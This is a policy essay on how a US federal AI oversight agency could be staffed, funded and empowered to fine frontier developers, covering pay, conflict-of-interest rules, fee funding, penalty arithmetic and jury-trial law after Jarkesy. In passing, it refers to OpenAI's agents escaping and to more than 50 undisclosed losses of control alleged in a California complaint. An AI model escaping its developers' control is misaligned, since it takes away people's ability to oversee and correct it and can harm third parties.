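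The UK AI Security Institute has done better without paying Silicon Valley salaries. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, or very roughly $85,000 to $190,000, plus a generous pension. The top figure is a little below the General Schedule's ceiling. The institute still attracted well-known people from the AI laboratories, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI.

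One reason is that Britain's technology companies generally pay less than America's, so an engineer in London gives up less by joining the government. The British institute's larger budget also pays for computing, research grants and colleagues, and good researchers dislike working without them. The institute began in 2023 as something like a startup inside the government, with senior political support and unusual freedom to hire.

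The British example suggests that Congress could raise CAISI's pay ceiling to the vice president's salary and the agency could still fail to recruit if directors kept leaving and nobody used its work. Pay may still matter, but stable funding and a director who stays for several years might be worth more to recruits than another $50,000.

### Annual appropriations or fees from developers?

Congress funds CAISI through annual appropriations. This keeps the office accountable to elected members but complicates hiring. When Congress is late with the budget, as it usually is, agencies operate under a temporary measure that normally holds spending at the old level and prevents them from starting much new work. If Congress passes nothing at all, most of the staff must stop work. The shutdown in the fall of 2025 lasted 43 days, and a frontier developer could train and release a model in that time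 while the people responsible for checking it were furloughed.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry. It bills companies a little over $300 for each hour its staff spend on an application or inspection, and reactor owners also pay an annual fee of more than $5 million for each operating reactor. Taxpayers cover activities that the law excludes from these fees, such as some international work.

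These fees give the commission only limited independence, because Congress still sets its budget every year and the fees mainly repay the Treasury. They also give reactor owners a reason to want a smaller regulator. In 2019, after years of complaints about rising charges, Congress limited the annual reactor fee and the commission's spending on overhead. The complaints had some merit, since a company billed by the hour can't control how many hours the government takes. But a developer that dislikes close inspection could make the same argument about an AI agency, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the developer wanted efficiency or less scrutiny.

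The fee provision in the June draft is stronger. CAISI could charge auditors and large developers enough to recover its costs, keep the money in a separate account, and spend it without another vote in Congress. The appropriated money would also remain available until spent, so CAISI would not lose it if hiring were slow in the first year. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld funding outside the annual appropriations process for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws money from the Federal Reserve.

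The developers could afford to fund the agency. If the five largest split the $14 million annual cost of an agency that uses licensed auditors, each would pay about $2.8 million. Even for a company that barely met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for "very large" developers, that would be less than 0.1% of its average annual AI spending. But with so few companies paying, the agency would need a reserve in case two of them merged or one refused to pay while it went to court.

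The agency needs an initial appropriation because the June draft requires CAISI to set fees by a formal rule, with public comments, and someone has to write that rule before CAISI can collect them. The FRONTIER Act's fee would not help much even later. Under the July House text, it covers the expense of registering large developers, which means keeping a list of names, addresses and owners. It would not pay for engineers to read incident reports.

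Independent funding also protects an agency better from Congress than from the president. In early 2025 the consumer bureau's acting director, a presidential appointee, declined to request its next payment from the Federal Reserve. If the president can fire the head of an AI agency at will, that person could do something similar by setting fees too low or leaving posts empty. A statute could set a minimum fee and require the agency to report its vacancies every quarter, which would at least make the neglect visible.

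In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different model, an independent standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Сизов. FINRA is a private organization that regulates stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. It is funded by the firms it oversees and exempt from federal pay limits, so an AI version could offer salaries much closer to those at the laboratories. But industry representatives sit on FINRA's board, and with only a handful of frontier developers, each developer would have far more influence than one brokerage among thousands. A private body also has less legal power. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

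### Shares, former employers and the next job

Most people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier developer, own shares in one, or hope to work for one later. Federal law treats each situation differently.

Conflict-of-interest rules are strictest for shares. It is a crime for federal employees to take a substantial part in a specific government matter that affects their own financial interests, or those of a spouse or minor child. Small holdings in public companies are exempt, generally up to $15,000 when the matter involves that particular company. The exemption doesn't cover shares in private companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly paid their staff in such shares. The rule on spouses would also apply to quite a few people, because couples in this field often work at different laboratories.

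Some regulators go further and forbid certain holdings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bars many of its employees from owning shares in companies on a list of those it regulates, and the FDA has similar limits on drug company shares. An AI agency should probably do the same for all of its technical staff. There are about five very large developers, so an employee who had to stay out of every matter involving one of them would miss about a fifth of the agency's most important work. A shareholder might also have to stay out of work on general AI rules, because those would affect all five.

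New employees who must sell their shares can often postpone the tax on their gains if they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Selling is harder when the company is private and decides who may buy its shares and when. The agency might have to let a recruit start on other companies' cases and sell at the next opportunity, with a firm deadline. Congress could also require developers to let departing employees sell when they join the regulator. But companies should not be allowed to give those employees an extra payment for leaving. Existing ethics rules normally bar officials from working on matters involving a former employer for two years if it gave them an exceptional payment of more than $10,000.

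Even without shares or a payment, a new official generally has to stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for one year, unless an ethics officer decides that the government's need outweighs the concern. The agency will sometimes want that exception. For example, if OpenAI's agents escaped again, the person best able to read the company's logs might have left it six months earlier. A reasonable compromise would be to let that person explain the systems to investigators while somebody else decides whether OpenAI broke a rule.

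The rules on leaving government are loose. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled personally, and senior ones may not lobby their old agency for a year. But most can join a company they regulated the day after they leave, provided they don't deal with the government on its behalf. An inspector who expected an offer from Anthropic might be gentle with Anthropic, perhaps without noticing. The law requires officials to step aside once they start negotiating for a job, but it can do little about an official who is only hoping for one.

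Banking law has a better rule. A senior examiner who was in charge of examining a bank for at least two months of their last year in government may not work for that bank for a year after leaving. Congress could apply the same rule to resident inspectors at AI laboratories and to the officials who supervise each developer's auditor. They could still join a different developer, a university or a nonprofit, so the rule should deter fewer applicants than a ban on working anywhere in the industry.

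The objection that strict rules shrink an already tiny pool of candidates is serious. In 2005 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal agency for medical research, banned its scientists from consulting for drug companies and initially planned to make thousands of employees sell shares in such companies. After protests, it limited the requirement to sell mainly to senior staff. In a survey the following year, nearly 40% of its researchers said they were looking for other jobs, or thinking about it, because of the new ethics rules. That figure surely overstates how many left, because saying this in a survey is much easier than resigning. But strict rules may deter candidates more than they drive out employees, since turning down an offer is also easier than resigning.

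The most important restrictions are those on holding shares and on joining a company one has just inspected, and they seem worth keeping even if the agency loses a few candidates. Blanket bans on former laboratory employees would exclude far more people and add little, since keeping new hires off their old employer's cases for a year removes most of the conflict. No ordinary ethics rule would have excluded Burns from CAISI for having worked at Anthropic. If the White House rejects people because it is quarreling with their last employer, each quarrel with another laboratory will shrink the pool of candidates.

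## How large must a civil penalty be to deter a large AI developer?

Even a well-staffed agency will struggle if a company can break the rules, pay the fine and still profit from the violation. Most of the federal AI bills set some form of $1 million daily fine. The largest developers earn that much in minutes, though it could quickly ruin a small one.

### Becker's rule and where it fails

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

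p × F > G

Here p is the probability that a violator pays, which combines the chances that the government notices the violation, brings a case and wins it. F is the fine. G is what the company gains from the violation, such as the cost of a test it skipped or the profit from releasing a model a month early. If the gain is $20 million and one violator in four pays, the fine has to exceed $80 million. A $30 million fine is larger than the gain, but its expected cost is only $7.5 million.

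A fine can also be set to cover the harm, so that a company takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The fine should then equal the harm divided by p (F = H/p). Suppose each violation does $100 million of harm and, again, one violator in four pays. Four violations do $400 million of harm but lead to only one fine on average, so the fine must be $400 million. If it were only $100 million, the company would expect to pay $25 million per violation, and it would save money by not buying a $30 million safeguard that prevented all the harm.

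When a company gains more from a violation than the harm it causes, it can pay a fine based on harm and still profit. Congress might accept that for late paperwork but not for careless handling of a dangerous model, so the safer choice is to base the fine on either the gain or the harm, whichever gives the larger fine.

Like tort liability, both formulas fail when the harm is larger than the company's assets. A developer worth $30 billion has no more to lose from a $500 billion disaster than from a $50 billion one. The best response is to fine the risky conduct before anything goes wrong. If skipping a security test adds a one in 10,000 chance of a $50 billion disaster, the expected harm is $5 million. If p is one in four, the right fine is $20 million, which a frontier developer can pay. But this works only if the agency learns about the skipped test in time.

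Another problem is that the company pays the fine while its managers make the decisions. A manager whose bonus depends on a release date, and who may work elsewhere by the time the case ends, has little reason to worry about a fine that shareholders will pay. Under the U.S. House's July text of the FRONTIER Act, ordinary fines fall only on the developer. Fines for breaking an emergency order could also reach anyone who knows about the order and helps the developer defy it, including an executive or a cloud computing company. Congress could also make companies take back bonuses after a serious violation, or threaten managers with prison in the worst cases.

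The hardest number to estimate is p, the probability that a violation is caught and fined, because an agency can count the violations it caught but not the ones it missed. For $100 million of harm, the right fine is $200 million if p is 50% and $1 billion if p is 10%, and nobody could say with confidence which is closer for AI developers. Companies have to guess too, and they can lower p by keeping poor records. Becker pointed out that a government can save money by raising fines instead of hiring inspectors, since the expected fine, p × F, can stay the same. In practice, a huge fine that almost nobody expects to pay may not have much effect, and it looks arbitrary when the agency finally imposes it.

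### What $1 million a day would cost two developers

The FRONTIER Act's usual maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues counts as a new one. A developer just over the bill's revenue threshold for "very large" companies, $5 billion over 36 months, takes in about $1.67 billion a year, or $4.6 million a day. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day.

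| | Just over the threshold | $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| One violation, as a share of revenue | 22% | 0.7% |
| Five violations at once | 110% | 3.6% |
| Breaking an emergency order ($10 million a day) | 219% | 7.3% |
| European Union cap (3% of yearly worldwide revenue) | $50 million | $1.5 billion |
| Time for one violation to reach the EU cap | 50 days | 1,500 days |

Suppose that each company releases a model 30 days before finishing safety work the law requires, and earns extra profit equal to 4% of its revenue for those 30 days. The smaller company gains about $5.5 million and risks a $30 million fine for a single violation, so the fine deters it if p is above 18%. The larger company gains $164 million, so it would profit from the early release even if it were certain to pay the $30 million.

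Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the minimum fine is $1 million a day, and a company that refuses testing may not release its model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described $1 million a day as "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies", which is hard to believe of a fine worth 0.7% of revenue. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, $1 million is about 0.1% of a day's revenue. The ban would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

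Revenue isn't a perfect measure of a company's ability to pay. A developer just over both of the bill's thresholds would have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years while earning $5 billion, so its investors would in effect pay the fine. They might object, or they might see $1 million a day as a small addition to a budget of $9 million a day.

### How many violations is that?

The maximum fine could exceed the $50 billion company's gain if prosecutors can count several violations at once. The early release might break the developer's own safety framework, lack the required public report, and involve three models instead of one. If the company were certain to pay, six violations would be enough. If the probability of paying, p, were one half, eleven would be needed to exceed the gain.

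The FRONTIER Act doesn't explain how to count violations, though the arithmetic is fairly clear for a late incident report. If a hypothetical developer took three weeks to report a break-in, it would miss the 72-hour deadline by 18 days and face a maximum penalty of $18 million. The maximum grows quickly when there are many incidents. California's complaint implies that there were more than 50 losses of control that OpenAI did not disclose. If a developer reported 53 incidents to the government 30 days late, and all of them met the bill's definition of a critical incident, the maximum would be $1.59 billion, slightly more than the EU could fine a company with $50 billion in revenue.

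A maximum penalty that could be $30 million or $1.5 billion, depending on how a lawyer counts violations, is a poor basis for deterrence. Companies would plan for the lower figure while prosecutors threatened the higher one. A court might also reject the higher figure because the Eighth Amendment prohibits excessive fines, although the Supreme Court has never decided whether that protects corporations. Congress could avoid most of these problems by defining a violation as one missed duty for one model or one incident.

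The June draft of the Great American AI Act uses the same daily formula. The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that this might be weaker than the state laws, which have no clear daily limit and might allow several fines on the same day. But the federal formula looks tougher on a single violation that lasts for days. Under the federal text, a report filed 18 days late would count as 18 violations, whereas a prosecutor under California's law would have to persuade a judge that it was more than one.

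### The maximums in the bills, the states and existing regimes

| Bill or law | Maximum civil fine |
|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024, lapsed) | $1 million a day |
| S. 2938 (2025) and Senator Blackburn's draft (2026) | None stated; the minimum is $1 million a day |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for failing to register; $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order |
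| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | $3 million per violation after the first |

Romney's 2024 Senate bill would have capped penalties per day rather than per violation, so a company that broke five rules at once might still have owed only $1 million a day. The same cap would have applied to chip sellers and data center owners, who would also have had duties under the bill.

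By contrast, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, sets a high minimum penalty and no maximum. A developer that handed over one document a day late would owe at least $1 million, whatever its excuse, and there is no upper limit even for a developer that hid a dangerous model. A high minimum can also backfire, because officials who think it unfair may not bring the case.

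The FRONTIER Act's fine for failing to register is the weakest in the table. A large developer could run its models for a year without registering and owe $3.65 million, less than some AI researchers earn. The same fine applies to giving false information about who owns the company. Prosecutors could argue that the general $1 million penalty also covers registration, since both are in the same section of the bill, but courts usually apply the more specific provision.

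The bill also has no fine for auditors. It forbids them from knowingly misrepresenting a material fact in their reports, and an auditor that did so would risk its license, but the civil penalties for breaking the auditing rules apply only to developers.

Existing federal regulators mostly have lower limits.

| Regime | Maximum civil fine in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Workplace safety | $16,550 for a serious violation; $165,514 if willful or repeated |
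| Consumer products | $120,000 per violation; $17.15 million for a related series |
| Vehicle safety | $27,874 per violation; about $139 million for a related series |
| Nuclear power | $372,240 per violation per day |
| Export control | $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |

Agencies normally raise most of these limits for inflation every January. In 2026 they kept the 2025 amounts because the shutdown had prevented the government from publishing the October 2025 price index, which the adjustment depends on. The consumer product limits change only every five years and are due to rise in January 2027.

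The penalties in the AI bills are larger than these in dollars, but often no more severe relative to income. A typical 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $960,000 a day, and the nuclear maximum is nearly 40% of that. Adjusting fines for inflation won't help much with AI companies. If a developer's revenue doubles in a year while the fine rises by 3%, the fine falls by almost half relative to revenue.

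### Choosing a formula

A fixed limit is easy to understand, and it tells a small developer the largest fine it could face. The FRONTIER Act gives larger developers more duties, and Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said it "recognizes that not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the act mostly treats developers the same on fines, since the usual limit is $1 million for both Google and a start-up that has just trained its first frontier model.

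The EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for civil penalties in the United States "tied to global annual revenue that escalate with repeated violations". Anthropic would be subject to such fines itself, but Alphabet has far larger revenue and could owe about $12 billion under a 3% limit. Alphabet might fairly object that most of its revenue comes from advertising and has nothing to do with frontier models.

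A penalty capped at a share of revenue would also do little to deter a company that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing. A framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. A company could meet the spending test with no revenue, and a cap of 3% of revenue would then be zero. The statute would need either a minimum cap in dollars, like the EU's, or a cap based on AI spending.

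Making a company give up its profits from a violation is fair but isn't enough by itself to deter violations. If the probability of a penalty, p, is below one, a company that only has to return its gains will still profit on average. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deals with this by estimating what a company saved by delaying a pollution control, then adding an amount for the seriousness of the violation. A similar calculation for AI would be harder because, unlike the price of a pollution filter, the value of reaching the market a month before a competitor is largely guesswork.

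Export law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, so a company that ships $100 million of banned chips can owe $200 million. If the company gained the full $100 million, the fine would deter it only if the chance of being fined, p, was above one half. The profit on a sale is normally much less than its price, so a lower chance would normally be enough. A reckless training run has no sale price, but Congress could set the maximum fine at a multiple of the run's cost.

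The best approach is probably to cap the penalty at $1 million per violation per day, 3% of worldwide revenue, or three times the gain, whichever is highest. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the 3% limit would deter the early release if p were above 11%, without any argument about how many violations took place.

The higher the maximum penalty, the more important it is to guide judges and officials in choosing an amount below it. Statutes usually list aggravating factors, such as intent, earlier violations, concealment and serious harm, and mitigating factors, such as a quick repair, cooperation and limited means. The FRONTIER Act's penalty clauses list neither. *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, a U.S. Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn, directs judges to consider how serious a violation is and whether the company has done it before,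 but only for companies that fail to report how AI affects their jobs. For a developer that releases an untested frontier model, the draft sets only a minimum penalty of $1 million a day.

### Do fines change how companies behave?

Other industries provide fairly good evidence that fines improve safety, but much weaker evidence on how large they need to be. Amelia Haviland and colleagues (2012) compared injury records at Pennsylvania factories before and after federal safety inspections. Injuries fell by an average of 19% to 24% a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a fine, but they found no improvement after inspections without one. Factories with problems serious enough for a fine may have had more room to improve, so the fines may not explain all of the decline.

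They also found no effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees. That is discouraging for AI, because the leading developers have thousands. Perhaps the fines were too small for large employers to notice, or perhaps large employers already had safety staff who had fixed the easier problems.

An experiment in India is stronger evidence that inspections need to be backed by penalties. In a study published in 2018, Esther Duflo and her colleagues worked with the state regulator in Gujarat to inspect a random group of plants more often. Those plants were more than twice as likely to receive an inspection and a citation. But the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties on them, and their average pollution did not fall significantly. A federal AI agency that issued many notices but rarely fined anyone might also fail to change developers' behavior.

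A fine can also deter companies that didn't receive it. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied water pollution records from American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across that mill's state fell by about two-thirds, and nearly all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation for being willing to fine. In Becker's terms, the other mills seem to have raised their estimate of p. There are only about five very large AI developers, so all of them would certainly hear about a fine on one.

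Publicizing a fine seems to add to its deterrent effect. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about workplaces whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually around $40,000. To isolate the effect of the publicity, Matthew Johnson (2020) compared what happened after fines just above and just below the cutoff, which were nearly identical in size. A press release led to 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within five kilometers, about the same improvement as 210 extra inspections would have achieved.

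Publicity can't be relied on to replace fines. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) studied share prices after hundreds of environmental violations by public companies. The companies lost about as much value as they paid in legal penalties, with no sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. Customers punish companies that cheat them but often keep buying from companies that harm other people. Many possible victims of a frontier model are third parties, as Hugging Face was in July.

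Some evidence also supports raising fines on repeat offenders. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer (2020) modeled how industrial plants respond to the EPA, which treats repeat violators of air pollution rules much more harshly. They estimated that if the agency stopped doing so but collected the same amount in fines, the damage from pollution would rise by 164%. This estimate comes from a simulation and depends on its assumptions, but it fits the intuition that a company has good reason to fix a problem after a first fine if the next one would be much larger.

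None of these researchers studied a company that earns $137 million a day, and most of the fines they studied would be too small for such a company to notice. Their results support frequent, public fines that increase for repeat violations, but the case for fines in the hundreds of millions of dollars still rests mostly on Becker's arithmetic.

### Would heavy fines discourage reporting?

The most serious objection to large fines is that they give companies a reason to hide problems. An AI agency would depend on incident reports, and an engineer who knows that a report could cost the company $400 million may feel pressure not to write it. The objection is correct if companies pay the same fine whether or not they report the violation themselves. Suppose the fine is $400 million and the government has a one-in-four chance of finding a violation that a company doesn't report. The company would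 pay an average of $100 million if it stays silent, compared with $400 million if it reports.

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell described the solution in 1994. The fine for a company that reports itself should be slightly less than p × F, here just under $100 million. The company then does better by reporting but still expects to pay almost $100 million for any violation, so the discount barely weakens deterrence. A separate fine for failing to report raises the expected penalty for not reporting and allows a smaller discount. The large fine for concealment makes the offer attractive, so cutting fines for everyone would give companies less reason to report.

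The EPA's record fits this theory. Its audit policy can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own checks, normally reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly. The company may still have to give up what it saved by breaking the rules. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities with a recent inspection or enforcement action were more likely to report themselves under the policy. Their study can't show what heavy fines would do without a discount, since all of these companies could get one, but it suggests that tough enforcement and honest reporting can coexist.

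The FRONTIER Act sets fines but does not guarantee a lower fine for a developer that reports its own violation, though a judge could choose to impose one. State attorneys general who received the report could also sue the developer over what it disclosed. A company's lawyers would consider that risk before the public benefits of reporting.

Congress could fix this in a few sentences. A developer that followed the rules and reported an escape on time should owe nothing, since an incident is not always a violation. If the report revealed a violation, the law could reduce the penalty by a fixed share, say three-quarters, if the developer reported before the government found out and then repaired the problem. Repeat offenders and companies that had falsified records would get no reduction. State attorneys general would have to honor the same terms, or the reduction would give developers little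 incentive to report.

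## Who may impose the penalty, the agency or a court?

The FRONTIER Act would not let the under secretary impose fines. If a developer reported an incident late, for example, the U.S. attorney general or a state attorney general would have to sue to collect a penalty. Many regulators can impose fines themselves, which is usually quicker. But the Constitution gives defendants a right to a jury in many penalty cases, and in 2024 the Supreme Court began enforcing that right more strictly against agencies.

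### Three routes to a fine

An agency that imposes its own fines acts as both prosecutor and judge. Its enforcement staff file a complaint, and an administrative law judge employed by the same agency hears the case without a jury. The agency's leaders can review the decision before it becomes final. The company may then appeal to a federal appeals court, which must accept the agency's factual findings if enough evidence supports them. The agency also decides whether to settle and for how much.

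The administrative judge's decision often takes about a year, and the agency's review of that decision can take much longer. The SEC began a fraud case against George Jarkesy, an investment adviser, in 2013. The SEC's administrative judge ruled in 2014, but the commissioners did not issue a final order until 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024).

Some agencies can instead sue in federal court using their own lawyers. The two sides exchange documents and question witnesses, and if they don't settle, a jury decides whether the company broke the law. A case that reaches trial usually takes around three years from filing, though most end sooner. The agency still controls settlement, but a judge has to approve any deal that includes a court order.

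In the third route, the agency investigates and then asks the Justice Department to sue. The steps in court are the same, but the department's own review can add months, and it may decide not to sue. The attorney general controls settlement, so the agency can object to a low settlement but can't block it. This route is the default, because agencies can go to court on their own only if Congress has said so. The FTC has a useful mix of this route and suing on its own. It must offer most of its penalty cases to the Justice Department first, but it can sue by itself if the department doesn't act within 45 days.

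### What the right to a jury covers

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law" worth more than $20. When the states ratified it in 1791, common-law courts used juries and mostly awarded money, while courts of equity had no juries and mostly ordered people to do something or give something back.

Modern regulatory fines didn't exist when the Seventh Amendment was ratified in 1791, so judges look for the closest equivalent from that time. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the government had sued a Virginia real estate developer for filling in wetlands. The Supreme Court asked whether the claim resembled one that common-law courts used to hear, and whether those courts could have granted the same remedy. It gave more weight to the remedy. Only common-law courts imposed fines to punish or deter, so the developer had a right to a jury on whether he had broken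 the law, though the judge could still set the amount.

The government had taken Tull to court, but ten years earlier, in *Atlas Roofing*, the Supreme Court had considered whether Congress could avoid a jury by giving penalty cases to an agency. Two employers had challenged workplace safety fines, and the Court upheld the agency's power to impose them because the safety law had created duties "unknown to the common law". One rule let builders cut a trench wall at 90 degrees in solid rock but only 26 degrees in loose sand. Under the common law, a worker injured in a collapse could have sued, but nobody could have sued simply because a wall was too steep.

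The Supreme Court put these cases under the "public rights" exception to the jury requirement. The exception covers matters that Congress and the executive could historically settle without a court, such as taxes, customs, immigration and veterans' benefits. It goes back to an 1856 case in which the government had seized and sold the land of a customs collector who failed to hand over public money. The Court has never fully defined the exception. After *Atlas Roofing*, agencies could argue that it covered almost any new duty Congress created.

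The Court rejected that argument in *Jarkesy*. Jarkesy had raised about $24 million from 120 investors, and the SEC found that he and his firm had misled them about the funds' strategy, auditor and value. It fined them $300,000 through its own process, using a power Congress granted in 2010. The Court ruled six to three that they should have had a jury. The fine was a punishment because its size depended on how blameworthy they were and the SEC did not have to give the money to the investors. The claim was also essentially fraud, which courts had handled since before the country's founding. Congress could not turn it into a public right by assigning it to an agency.

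The majority distinguished *Atlas Roofing* but declined to say whether other decisions had already overruled it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose fines.

### Fines that a company can refuse to pay

In the next major case, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million in 2024 for failing to protect customers' location data. News reports in 2018 had revealed that a Missouri sheriff obtained people's locations from the carriers' data by uploading irrelevant documents to a service that was supposed to require a warrant or similar authorization. Both companies paid, then argued in appeals courts that the FCC had denied them a jury, and AT&T won while Verizon lost.

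The Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight to one on June 4, 2026. Chief Justice Roberts explained in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) that the FCC's orders didn't oblige the companies to pay. The FCC can't seize a company's assets, charge interest, or hold an unpaid order against it in another proceeding. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case to a jury, as if the FCC had never found any facts.

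Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with that reading of the law but dissented because he thought the companies deserved another chance. The FCC had ordered them to pay within 30 days, and no carrier had ever received a jury trial in such a case.

The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) points out that Congress could copy this arrangement for AI, and at least eleven other statutes contain similar arrangements. The main advantage is that people who understand sandboxes and training logs would write the first account of what went wrong. A public order might also embarrass the developer into paying.

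But a developer could save a lot of money by waiting. Suppose the agency ordered it to pay $400 million and the Justice Department sued on the last possible day, five years later. If the developer earned 5% a year on its money, it could set aside $313 million at the start and have the full amount before the trial began. The department might also never sue. It had not issued a formal policy on unpaid FCC fines after the ruling, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties Elevates the Importance of DOJ's Enforcement*.

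An unpaid order would also make it harder to raise fines for repeat offenders, because the agency could not treat the order as proof of an earlier violation and would have to prove the old facts again. Congress could reduce the delay by giving the Justice Department six months to sue instead of five years, and letting the agency sue if the department didn't. Charging interest from the date of the order would be riskier, since the FCC's system survived partly because it charged no interest.

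### Is a late safety report an old claim or a new duty?

Congress could let an AI agency impose binding fines itself only if each fine fit the public rights exception. Appeals courts have disagreed about how to apply that exception since *Jarkesy*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026).

| Case and appeals court | Reason for the fine | Could the agency impose it without a jury? |
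|---|---|---|
| *Axalta*, Third Circuit | Badly packed paint on a cargo flight | Yes |
| *Sligo Creek*, Fourth Circuit | Health and safety violations at a nursing home | Yes |
| *Ortega*, Fifth Circuit, and *Bonan*, Seventh Circuit | Unsafe banking and breach of duty | Yes |
| *Sun Valley*, Third Circuit | Breaking the terms of seasonal farm jobs | No |
| *Texas Tobacco Barn*, Fifth Circuit | Selling unauthorized vapes | No |

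A fine for a late incident report looks most like the one in the paint case, where an administrative judge fined a supplier $1,900 after the lid of a can came loose during a FedEx shipment. The court, in an opinion by Chief Judge Chagares, upheld the fine because the shipping rules were detailed technical instructions, like the trench rules in *Atlas Roofing*. A 72-hour reporting deadline is just as specific and has no obvious common-law predecessor. In the nursing home case, the court also noted that the government could fine a home even if no resident was hurt, whereas an ordinary common-law suit required an injury. Similarly, a developer could be fined for reporting an escape late even if the escape harmed no one.

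Other AI violations look more like common-law claims. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements in the reports they publish about new models, a violation close to fraud. A fine for carelessly letting a model damage another company's servers would resemble a negligence claim. It's less clear how a court would treat a developer that broke its own published safety framework. In *Sun Valley*, the judges compared a farm's failure to provide promised housing and kitchen access to a breach of contract. A safety framework is also a written commitment, but the developer makes it to the public rather than to a particular worker.

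Even fines for late reports might fail in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Its judges ask whether Congress and the executive have historically regulated the field without the courts. Banking regulation passed that test and vaping regulation did not, although the government argued that its tobacco rules were new. Frontier AI has almost no regulatory history, so the government might well lose there too. Heigis (2026), who studied aviation fines, also reads *Jarkesy* strictly, to mean that any fine meant to punish or deter is the kind of remedy that calls for a jury, however new the violation, and that courts can't easily add to the list of public rights.

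The Fifth Circuit has also made it harder for an agency to avoid the problem by ordering a company to change its conduct instead of fining it. In March 2026 the court threw out an FTC order that barred Intuit, a tax software company, from advertising products as free. The judges held that the FTC had to bring its claim in federal court because the claim resembled fraud, even though the agency wasn't seeking a fine.

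The Supreme Court may settle some of this soon. It agreed in April to review the farm case, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC* (2026). The California Farm Bureau's *U.S. Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards* gives November 10 as the scheduled argument date. The Court normally decides such cases by the following summer, so Congress may not have the answer if it drafts an AI bill early in 2027.

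The statute should therefore let an AI agency sue for penalties in court as well as impose them itself. If the agency could only impose them itself and a court struck that power down, it could not collect a penalty until Congress amended the law. The statute should also let any company facing an in-house case move it to federal court. A small developer might choose to stay with the agency's judge because a jury trial costs much more.

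### The attorney general and the states

The July text of the FRONTIER Act avoids the jury problem by sending every penalty case to court. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the attorney general can sue for a fine and an injunction (a court order to comply), but the under secretary can't sue.

Enforcement would then depend on the priorities of the Justice Department, which might turn down a case because the evidence is weak, its lawyers are busy, or the president doesn't want it. Some commentators quoted by the Congressional Research Service expect rulings like *Jarkesy* to create little extra work for the department. That is plausible for AI, since a handful of very large developers would produce only a few big cases. The greater danger is that the department would be unwilling to bring them. Trump's June executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against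 people who use AI for hacking, and in September he chose a voluntary accord for the developers themselves.

The bill would let state attorneys general opt in. Those who did would receive developers' incident and risk reports, and any one of them could sue for the same fines and injunctions. Auditors could also refer violations directly to them, so a case could reach a state without the under secretary's help. California sued OpenAI less than seven weeks after serving its subpoena, which shows that a state can act fairly fast.

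The rules for dividing cases favor the federal government:

- **Notice.** A state must send the U.S. attorney general its complaint before filing, or at the same time if earlier notice isn't feasible.
- **Intervention.** The attorney general can join the state's case, argue any point in it, and appeal.
- **Stays.** If the attorney general sues first, no state can sue that developer over the same violations while the federal case is pending. If the state sues first and the attorney general follows, the court must pause the state's case on any violations that overlap.

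The state's case resumes if a court dismisses the federal one without "a binding resolution on the merits". Pausing the state's case is sensible when the federal case is serious, because a company shouldn't have to defend itself twice at once. But a U.S. attorney general could also use a weak suit to shield a company from a larger state penalty. Suppose California sought $18 million for a late report, and the Justice Department then sued over the same report and settled for $100,000. If the settlement counted as a binding resolution, which seems likely, California would get nothing. The bill doesn't let states object to such a settlement, and it doesn't require a judge to decide whether the amount is adequate.

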